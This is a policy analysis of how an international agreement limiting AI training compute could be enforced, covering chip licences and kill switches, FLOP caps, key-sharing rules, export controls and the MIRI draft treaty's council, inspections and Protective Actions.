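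Chatham House explains that the conditions on countermeasures also apply in cyberspace. Without a compute agreement, training a powerful model normally breaks no international obligation, so a cyberattack can't be a countermeasure against it. If an agreement bans a training run, carrying it out is a breach, and a hack that pauses the run might qualify as an urgent and reversible countermeasure. Physical destruction would probably count as force, which is never a lawful countermeasure.

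A compute agreement could also reduce the incentive for sabotage. Barnett and Scher ask whether credible promises of non-aggression might help states move from mutual threats to a verified agreement. The parties could promise not to interfere with declared and monitored data centres, even through cyber operations too mild to count as force, where the law is less settled. A government that feared sabotage would then have a reason to declare its facilities, but its rivals would have a list of targets if the agreement broke down.

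## Consequences carried out through chips and chip supply

Sabotage only works if a rival can find the data centre and reach it. A compute agreement could instead rely on chips that stop working unless somebody keeps giving them permission, so that no one has to vote or attack anything when a violation is discovered. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include some form of kill switch and three include licences that chip owners must renew. Three include AI chip export controls, which governments already use.

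### A licence that runs out

A chip licence is a time-limited cryptographic permission. Without a valid one, the chip stops working or slows down. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a deadman's switch, in which the chip runs only if it has recently received approval. Petrie prefers this to a simpler remote "off" signal, which can't reach a chip that its owner keeps offline in a shielded room.

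*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design for such a licence. The licence is a small file that names one chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. When the chip starts up, it checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about six days. The owner can load the file from a storage device, so the data centre doesn't need an internet connection.

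*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes licences that leave a chip running at reduced capacity after they expire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a RAND scheme in which the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 100 and take about 10 months to reach the example ban's limit.

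If a chip has only one licence check, an attacker has to disable only that check. The 2025 design instead uses thousands of small circuits, each of which checks for approval and controls something the chip can't do without, such as routing data. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the rest of the chip.

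### How quickly a refusal works

Suppose every chip in a country has a 30-day licence and the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month. If renewals stop today, a thirtieth of the chips will stop within a day, half within 15 days and all of them within 30. If all the chips renewed on the same date, they would all keep running until that date and then stop at once. Staggering the dates causes the accused government a small loss early on and gives it some time to settle the dispute. It also lets a violator keep computing in the meantime. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could still perform about five times the example ban's FLOP limit before its last licence lapsed.

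With shorter licences, refusing renewal takes effect sooner, but accidental failures to renew do more harm. The last column shows what would happen if a technical fault stopped all renewals for three days.

| Licence length | Half the chips stop within | All stop within | Chips stopped by a three-day fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 43% |
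| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 3% |

Owners could renew licences early to keep a reserve. A five-day reserve would keep every chip running through a five-day network fault, but it would also delay the effect of every refusal to renew by five days, because in both cases the chip receives no new licence. The parties might reasonably choose short licences for large clusters, which have permanent staff and backup connections, and longer ones for small sites.

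Owners might also save up licences before breaking the agreement. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. His 2024 licence design includes an allowance but no expiry date, so an unused licence remains usable. To guarantee that chips stop completely within 30 days, the parties would have to add an expiry date and a clock that the owner can't turn back.

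### Limits on total FLOP

A licence holder can spend the month answering queries or training a banned model. A limit on total FLOP is meant to stop only the banned run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which each chip counts its own operations and halts at a preset total. But if 1,000 chips share a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, each performs only 10²¹, which is a month of ordinary work. A limit low enough to stop that run would also stop honest users.

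The count therefore has to follow the model from chip to chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that can monitor everything going in and out. As Al Ramiah and colleagues explain, these processors could attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording the computation that went into it. Adding up the receipts, starting from the random numbers with which training began, gives the total for the run. If that total reaches 9.99 × 10²³ FLOP and the next step would exceed a limit of 10²⁴, the processors block that step. Because this prevents the violation, nobody has to determine whether one occurred. If someone breaks open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip.

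This would not affect chips without the enclosure. Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that developers could split a training run into parts that each stay below the limit. Ansari adds that developers can transfer much of one model's ability to another, which then needs far less training.

Better training methods would also weaken the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at the slow rate, or 1.7 × 10²² at the fast one. The parties would have to lower the limit in chips they had already sold by updating the software. To make owners install the updates, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop working if it goes about three months without one. A FLOP limit would then also depend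 on someone signing the updates.

### Who holds the keys

Engineers can design a chip to accept a licence only if several governments have signed it. Suppose that five governments hold keys.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop a country's chips | Who can keep a violator's chips running |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Any one government | Only all five together |
| Three of five | Any three governments | The violator and two friends |
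| Any one | Only all five together | The violator alone |

If all five signatures are required, a single refusal stops the chips. A government could refuse to sign without alleging a violation, perhaps because of a tariff dispute. If the United States and China each had to sign for the other's chips, one country's refusal would probably provoke the other's, and within 30 days neither would have a licensed chip running.

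In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see some value in such a mutual veto. They don't expect governments to use it often, but it would let a country that is falling behind press the leading country to slow down or share its technology. It might also reward the country that depends less on AI, because that country would lose less from a shutdown and could more easily threaten one.

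Updates to the rules have the same problem. If every government has to sign an update and the talks fail, all the chips lock. A government that had secretly freed its own chips could make the talks fail on purpose to lock everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority, or even a single government, extend the existing rules. But if one signature is enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and quietly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

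Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to prevent particular users' chips from being switched off. This guards against coercion, but an accused major state could sign for itself, which restores the ordinary veto. With five signatory states, the parties could instead ignore a government's signature for chips on its own territory and require signatures from two of the other four. The chips would then stop only if at least three of those four refused to sign, so a violator would need two allies to keep its chips running.

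None of these rules affects a chip that doesn't check for signatures. A state with its own chip factories can go back to making such chips, though Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for the other states to react. A state with power over a chip designer may be able to evade the rules faster. The manufacturer signs a chip's firmware, its built-in software, and Petrie warned in a 2024 paper that anyone with the signing key could make altered firmware look genuine. Nvidia is an American company, so China would want to know what prevents the US government from ordering it to remove the restrictions on American chips. As one safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in every device, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ.

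Locking both sides' chips could be worse than not locking them if the locks fail on only one side. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of two rivals, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A government gains by breaking the agreement first if V × w × (1 − d) is greater than 1, where V is the value of winning, w is the first violator's chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided, and d is the chance of catastrophe. If V is 1.5 and w is 75 per cent, a government will keep the agreement only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 11 per cent. If the violator has unlocked its own chips while its rival's stay locked, and this raises w to 90 per cent, that threshold rises to 26 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, but this added incentive to break the agreement is why Aarne and Petrie think one based on verification alone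 would probably be more stable, since the other side's chips would not be locked and it could respond at once.

### Coercion, stolen keys and hospitals

Ansari points out that the IAEA can't switch off a member's nuclear plants remotely, and he expects countries that import chips to resist letting the few that produce them switch the chips off remotely. The subject is already sensitive in China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any.

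Anyone who stole the signing keys could license as many chips as they liked, and if all copies of the keys were destroyed, the chips could never run again. Splitting the keys among several holders can reduce both dangers, depending on how many holders must sign. Suppose each of five governments has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of losing its key beyond recovery. If all five must sign, the chance of a permanent shutdown is about 5 per cent a year. If three are enough, it is about 0.001 per cent, and a thief would still have to steal three keys. Petrie's 2025 paper also recommends keeping backups in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only some of them.

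The harm to civilians may be harder to avoid. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may well rent its computing power from a cloud company. If governments refuse to license that company's chips, they stop the hospital's scan readings as well as the suspected training run. Licences apply to individual chips, so governments could refuse them only for the suspected clusters, if they know which those are.

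Aarne and Petrie propose two further protections. Chips in small clusters with slow connections could always be free to run anything, which would help a hospital that owns ten chips. Approved tasks, such as running a model that experts have found safe, could also be permanently permitted, which would help a hospital that rents chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such guarantees would be very difficult to build into early versions. The small-cluster exemption would also help some violators. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a small exempt cluster could run a banned model once somebody had trained it.

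### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based on published research rather than his own tests. His middle rating, "requires R&D", means an idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Method | What exists | What is only proposed | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Signed firmware on the H100, and Intel processors with features that customers pay to unlock | Licences that a hostile government can't bypass | Requires R&D |
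| Off-switches throughout the chip | A design on paper | A chip that contains them | Requires R&D |
| FLOP limits | Performance counters on the H100 | Tamper-resistant counts that follow a model | Requires R&D |
| Shared keys for training runs | Cryptography for joint signatures | A working system, and a rule for a party that doesn't reply | Speculative |
| Export controls on chips | Laws in force | Nothing | Currently deployable |

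Petrie was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that engineers could build a proof of concept for firmware licences in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that existing chips might support them within a year. The two assessments are compatible because Petrie accepted that his firmware version would be vulnerable to owners who can physically modify their chips, as a government could.

Ansari cites an estimate that hardware offering more protection would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the system would be in place between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Ansari doesn't think the hardware has to withstand every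 attack by a state, provided that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find. This standard is sensible while inspectors have access, but it offers little protection against a government that has already expelled them.

Until then, the parties could cut power to the chips. Barnett describes governments disconnecting their chips and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it, as a last resort when nobody trusts the monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Cutting power doesn't require new chips, but it needs the host government's cooperation and also stops lawful work.

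### Cutting off new chips

Suspending supply doesn't depend on features in the violator's chips. The parties could agree that exporters may ship chips only to countries with a current certificate of good standing, which the inspectorate would renew every month. If the inspectorate withheld the certificate after a violation, customs officers would stop the next shipment.

The supplies needed to make AI chips come from only a few places. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make that high-bandwidth memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

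The United States and its partners control all of these bottlenecks, so suspending supply would be a far more credible penalty against China than against the United States. Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to cut off the country they depend on for their defence. China could withhold other materials, such as rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and chip-making equipment. It announced broad controls on rare earths in October 2025, then suspended the controls for a year the next month as part of a truce with Washington. An agreement could penalise China by suspending its chip supply and the United States by suspending its rare earth supply, though the two penalties would be difficult to balance.

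The main weakness of a supply cut is that it leaves the violator's existing chips running. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and receives 50,000 more every month. After a 60-day suspension, it has 1 million instead of 1.1 million, or 9 per cent fewer. It needs only 1,000 to complete a banned run in a month. Chips also wear out slowly. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. Even if every fault had been permanent, only about 6 per cent of the chips would fail in a year at that rate.

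A longer suspension of chip supply does more harm to the violator. If rivals double their chip stocks every year and the violator's stays the same, its stock halves relative to theirs after one year. A supply cut can therefore restrict a violator's later models, even though it comes too late to affect the current one.

Suspending supplies of equipment and spare parts takes effect even more slowly. A factory that can't buy new machines can keep using its old ones, and one that loses parts and servicing will decline over months or years. Advanced chips also take about three months to make, so a factory that stopped starting new ones would still finish some already in production. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, as a last resort, halting production of new AI chips everywhere, which is feasible because so few factories make them. But this would punish every buyer for one party's violation.

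### What export controls on China show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which the US also banned in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even after the sales stopped, the chips already in China were enough for a run more than three times the limit in the example ban.

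Chips have also leaked through the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips performed like H100s, 1 per cent of them could complete a banned run in about three weeks. In 2024 investigators also discovered that, despite the controls, TSMC had made the main component of a Huawei AI chip, apparently after another Chinese company placed the order. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, later reported officials' claims that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these components.

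China has been slower to develop domestic substitutes. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. China can't buy EUV machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype but had not yet produced working chips with it. In Epoch AI's count, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, China has only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, though the count may miss many smuggled ones. The controls have probably left China with a good deal less computing power than it would otherwise have, but they haven't kept it below the example ban's limit.

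US export controls have also given Beijing a reason to reduce its need for foreign chips. Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia products even when Washington allowed the sale. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones allow steady evasion. Threatening a cut-off in a compute agreement could also speed up Chinese innovation. If the agreement promised reliable deliveries to a party that complied, Chinese companies would have more reason to buy foreign chips, and Beijing would have more to lose by breaking the agreement.

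Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Exporters could make this harder by delivering chips in small monthly lots and shipping each lot only after the buyer has shown inspectors the previous one installed in a declared facility.

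## Enforcement clauses in proposed AI agreements

Proposals for AI agreements tend to describe chips in more detail than the decision to stop a shipment or refuse a licence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft that contains the example limits, goes further than most. Its 15 articles provide for a council, inspections, a dispute procedure and a right to use force. The drafters published it in November 2025 as an illustration. They call many of its numbers guesses and accept that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist.

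### A council of two

Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. The council approves challenge inspections, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads a technical body. It takes every "proactive" decision by consensus, and either government can veto the technical body's decisions. An accused member can therefore block any decision against itself.

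The Director-General's one emergency power is to immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that parties must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. For example, if the Director-General cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP after learning of a more efficient training method, either government could restore the old limit a month later by withholding its approval.

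It is unclear whether a member could veto the change during those 30 days. Article III gives members a general veto over the technical body, and the drafters' commentary says that this veto applies to the body's rapid decisions. If those include emergency changes, such a change would stand only if neither government objected. The draft also doesn't say whether the Director-General could reissue the same change after it lapsed.

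The agreement also has no fallback if the two governments can't agree on a Director-General or a budget. Only council members pay for the technical body. Either government could therefore disable much of the agreement without vetoing any penalty, as the United States did to the WTO's appeals system.

### Stopping a run or switching off chips

The training rules in Article IV make better use of the veto. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so a disagreement blocks the run. But the rule stops only reported runs, and either government could delay the other's lawful research over an unrelated dispute.

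During an approved run, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers the run safe. The article doesn't define "worrisome" or set a penalty for ignoring the order. The government hosting the run could presumably veto the order if it sits on the council.

Article IV also requires a party that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it. The run can resume only with the technical body's approval. This requirement makes sense when a government discovers a run by one of its own companies, but the literal wording would also require China to halt a run it discovered in Texas, which is presumably unintended.

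Article VII contains the nearest thing to an automatic consequence. If the technical body concludes that it can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, even if nobody has proved a violation, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The IAEA can similarly report that it is "not able to verify" a state's compliance, but its report doesn't shut anything down. A council member could apparently veto the technical body's conclusion and so prevent the shutdown. The article also mentions chips that the council could disable remotely, but the council would need consensus for that too.

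### From a complaint to a finding

A party with a complaint first writes to the government it suspects. Under Article XI, that government has 36 hours to acknowledge the letter and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 times the banned amount of computation in five days.

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complainant can take the case to the council and request a challenge inspection. The council has no deadline for deciding whether to call for one, but once it does, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

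The drafters say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it, while under the draft an inspection in China needs China's vote. The inspected government must also approve the inspectors, though the technical body would keep lists of approved people ready. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

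This could work quickly against a small country that neither the United States nor China wants to protect. It would work against either of those two only if the accused country consented. Both governments would still run their own intelligence operations, and the technical body must pass them everything it learns. China might therefore have good evidence of an American violation but be unable to obtain a finding.

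If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. These penalties are not ranked or tied to particular breaches, so registering chips late could lead to any of the same penalties as a secret training run. They are all discretionary, because the council must agree on them after the violation. An accused member keeps its vote.

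The drafters considered decommissioning the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI systems. Because this choice allows faster violations, they needed a response procedure that could take effect within days.

### Protective Actions

Under Article XII, any party may take a Protective Action if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing artificial superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. The party doesn't need a finding or the council's permission. A Protective Action is therefore a pre-authorised consequence,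 which parties may impose but don't have to.

The article doesn't say what makes evidence credible or who decides, so the government that wants to act will judge its own evidence. Article II makes its case easier to prove by requiring the parties to assume that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. The accuser has to show that the run took place, but not what it was for.

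That assumption may be too broad. An unapproved run just above 10²² FLOP also violates Article IV, and the drafters estimate that 16 H100 chips could complete one in about a week. Bombing a university over such a run would be unreasonable, and Article XII requires actions to be necessary and proportionate. But the government taking the action is again the first to judge whether it meets that standard.

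Force is supposed to be a last resort. Except in emergencies, a government should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both council members have a veto. The article doesn't say how long each step should last or how many a government must try. A training run that will finish in three days would surely count as an emergency, so the exception applies when the order of steps matters most.

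The list of earlier steps also leaves out the agreement's own dispute procedure. The drafters hope its deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling, but Article XII doesn't clearly require them to. The Iran deal left a similar gap, which governments later argued over. A sentence requiring the accuser to send a complaint first, except when a training run is about to finish, would reduce the ambiguity.

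The parties promise not to regard a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate against it. This promise doesn't cover milder steps, such as visa bans and trade restrictions. Read literally, the text allows a government to retaliate against a visa ban but not against an air strike on a data centre.

Council members have no exemption. The article applies to any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", so it would allow China or Denmark to sabotage an American data centre. In practice, few countries could do so, and neither China nor the United States is likely to keep a promise not to retaliate for an attack on its territory. But the clause does get around the veto, because even if an accused council member blocks the inspection, the finding and the sanctions, its rival still has permission to act.

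The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary or disproportionate. It decides by consensus, which protects the attacker. If China destroyed an American data centre by mistake, the council could rule against China only with China's vote. If a third country did it, the United States would need China's agreement to condemn the attack.

Stopping an attack could be similarly difficult. A Protective Action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the acting government decides that the threat is over. The draft doesn't specify which body issues the certificate. If the council issues it, or the technical body does so subject to a council veto, an attacking council member could block it. An innocent target might then have to surrender or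 destroy its chips to end the attack, and the draft doesn't provide for compensation.

The drafters acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They argue that deterrence works better when everyone knows the possible consequences, and that a written rule can limit abuse. For example, their article bans annexation and regime change, and requires the government taking action to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. These restraints would be useful if governments were going to attack anyway.

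However, the permission is legally doubtful, because a treaty probably can't authorise force against a state that objects at the time. The drafters cite precedents including Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These show that governments sometimes use sabotage or force to stop weapons programmes, but none of the targets had agreed to it beforehand.

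### Giving up the chips to leave

A party can withdraw under Article XV by giving 12 months' notice and claiming that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Both conditions have precedents in other treaties, but the departing government's obligations during the 12 months are unusual. It must transfer every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with its advanced chip-making equipment, to control approved by the council, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can still be a target of Protective Actions. The drafters say these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they could readily find.

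A country with a few small data centres might be able to bear this, but the United States would have to give up nearly all of its AI industry. A discontented government in that position would probably stay in the agreement and obstruct it, as Russia did when it halted New START inspections without withdrawing. The council would also have to approve where the chips went, and the draft doesn't take away a departing member's vote.

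The drafters mention stronger guarantees, including kill switches that each side could use on the other's chips. Another option is to put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. The departing government wouldn't need to cooperate, but the host would, and it might face heavy pressure from a major power that wanted its chips back. The draft includes neither measure because the drafters preferred to keep deterrence to a minimum.

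### What other proposals specify

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was about 300 times the lowest threshold but well below the highest. So even people who want a treaty disagree about which training runs should trigger it.

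They recommend a conditional treaty of their own. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and audit models above it. If the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, member states should ensure that its development pauses. Because the pause depends on a judgement about danger, a developer could be told to stop without having broken any rule.

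The recommendation is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. It first says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. The next sentence requires a pause when the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on them. Because testing is immature, an institute may often be unable to reach either conclusion. A treaty would have to specify whether training continues in the meantime.

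Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to each state and propose no penalty for a state that refuses to order a pause. Some tests require security clearance and deep access to a model, so the institutes might be judging their own countries' companies, and other countries would have to accept the results. Scholefield and colleagues cite joint British and American tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that institutes can cooperate, but those governments are close allies. When the paper appeared, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work.

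One older proposal in their review, made by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, has a firmer consequence. They proposed that an international organisation certify whether each country meets agreed AI standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack one. A country that lost its certificate would therefore lose trade without a vote on sanctions, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost access to controlled chemicals.

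Some evidence supports this approach. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties had worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. But trade in AI products may be harder to restrict than trade in chemicals, because many AI products cross borders as online services.

The Compute Pause Button proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues relies on blocking violations before they happen. They compare it to a payroll tax, which the employer withholds before paying the worker, so the state rarely has to collect the money afterwards. Similarly, a chip with a compute cap or an expired licence would stop by itself. For violations the chips do not prevent, they suggest fines, seizures, export bans and international sanctions.

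Most of their penalties would fall on companies, and some would escalate. A cloud provider that failed to check its customers could face fines, then a ban on access and finally prosecution. They cite the American bank TD, which the US Treasury fined $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to make similar checks. The Treasury could fine the bank because it was subject to American law. They acknowledge that the international body keeping the chip register might have no authority over governments. It would issue warnings for national regulators and suppliers to act on.

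| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides it has occurred | Who can block a response | Consequences | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, council measures | Any violation | US-China council | Either member | Monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips |
| MIRI draft, Protective Actions | Credible evidence of banned work towards superintelligence | The government that acts | Nobody beforehand | Sabotage, seizure or force | Still applies after withdrawal |
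| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Unacceptable risk | National safety institutes | The host government, by not acting | A pause in development | None specified |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Excess compute or undeclared chips | Chips, auditors and regulators | Whoever controls licences and supplies | Shutdown, fines, export bans | A policy framework, not a treaty text |

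### Major powers or a neutral body

The MIRI drafters give several reasons for putting the United States and China in charge. Most frontier AI development takes place in those two countries, so no agreement can work without them. Neither is likely to trust an outsider's word about the other, and both already have large intelligence services. The drafters think giving an international body enough spying capacity of its own would be unprecedented. A small council can also change the rules faster than a conference of 190 countries, and two powers acting together could pressure almost anyone else.

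This argument is strong for all countries except the two powers. If both want to stop a project in a third country, they have the means. If one of them is the violator, the council can't act, and the only response the draft guarantees may start a war. Adding members wouldn't help under a consensus rule, because each new member would add a veto.

Other countries would also have reason to object. The council can amend the agreement for everyone by its own consensus, while the other parties can only make recommendations. A country that disliked an amendment could leave only by surrendering its large chip clusters. Anything a country told the technical body about its data centres would go to both Washington and Beijing. Japan, for instance, might hesitate to declare a military facility on those terms.

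Taiwan is a particular difficulty because enforcement through chip supply depends on its factories and China doesn't recognise its government. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without joining, as it has with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under a separate arrangement with the United States. A similar approach might solve the problem of inspections, but Taiwan would still have no say in rules about its most important industry.

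Scholefield and colleagues briefly argue for a neutral body, at least for inspections, because they think it could reduce suspicion between states and the risk of conflict. An accusation from international inspectors would be harder to dismiss as a rival's invention, and it would give the other parties a better basis for a penalty than "credible evidence". But a neutral body can't compel a major power to open a building, and it would probably depend on the same two governments for money and intelligence.

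The two arguments are largely about different tasks. The great powers are better placed to gather intelligence and impose penalties, while a neutral body is better placed to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The technical body in the MIRI draft could make that decision if its reports on violations were exempt from the council's veto. Washington and Beijing might refuse, but they would be giving up less control than if they let the same body choose the penalty.

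### The order of the steps

None of these proposals contains an escalation schedule for states, with a trigger and a time limit for each penalty. The MIRI draft comes closest, but it sets short deadlines for letters and inspections and none for penalties. Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher had listed about 400 research questions on AI governance, including what emergency plan governments should have and whether sabotaging a rival's project would prompt further escalation. The MIRI draft, which they wrote with two colleagues, permits governments to use sabotage but doesn't settle either question.

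The draft's appendix describes steps governments might take before the full agreement. They would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures about chips, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would belong to these early steps. The appendix describes no penalty for a government that makes a false disclosure or fails to report a run. A small early penalty, such as suspending data exchange until the government corrects its report, would let the parties test a pre-agreed consequence before much depended on it.

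## A worked escalation schedule for a training limit

Suppose two powers, each able to veto joint decisions, agree to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They declare their data centres, admit inspectors and set up a panel of three experts. Each side picks one member, and an outside official names the chair if they can't agree on one. The schedule below and its three test cases are invented for illustration, and real negotiators would probably change most of the numbers.

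### The clock

At 40 per cent of its rated speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. It passes 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and reaches about 10²⁶ in 30 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. The cluster would pass that limit in 42 minutes. The largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100-equivalents, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

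The table shows which responses could stop a run before it passes 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the other side notices the run as soon as it starts.

| Response | Time needed | 1,000 chips (29 days) | 10,000 chips (3 days) | 100,000 chips (7 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse approval for a declared run | None | In time | In time | In time |
| Have the operator cut the power | 1 hour | In time | In time | In time |
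| Send inspectors | 24 hours | In time | In time | Too late |
| Wait for the government's explanation | 5 days | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Let seven-day chip licences lapse | Up to 7 days | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Wait for a formal finding | 40 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Stop chip deliveries | No effect on chips already there | Too late | Too late | Too late |

In practice nobody will notice a hidden run at once. If detection takes 20 days, clusters of 10,000 chips or more will already have broken the limit, and only a cluster of about 1,000 leaves time to intervene.

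A late response can still limit the size of the violation. Stopping the 100,000 chips after three days would hold the run to about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of what it would reach in 30 days. Once the run is over, the other side can only punish the violator or try to restrict the use of the model.

### How large the penalty has to be

A simple model gives a rough size for the penalty. The violator gains g units a day until the response takes effect, detection takes D days, the response takes another R days, and the chance of a finding is p. A penalty that costs the violator F units deters it if

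F × p > g × (D + R).

A violator gains 1 unit a day, is detected after 20 days and has a 70 per cent chance of being found in violation. If the response takes another 30 days, the penalty must be about 71 units (50 ÷ 0.7) to offset the gain. If it takes three days, the penalty must be about 33 units (23 ÷ 0.7).

| Detection | Response | Chance of a finding | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 30 days | 70% | 71 |
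| 20 days | 30 days | 90% | 56 |
| 10 days | 30 days | 70% | 57 |
| 20 days | 3 days | 70% | 33 |

Responding faster helps most here because the 30-day response accounts for more than half of the delay. A faster response may also leave less time to gather evidence, which could lower the chance of a finding. But the three-day response still requires a smaller penalty than the 30-day response unless that chance falls below about 32 per cent.

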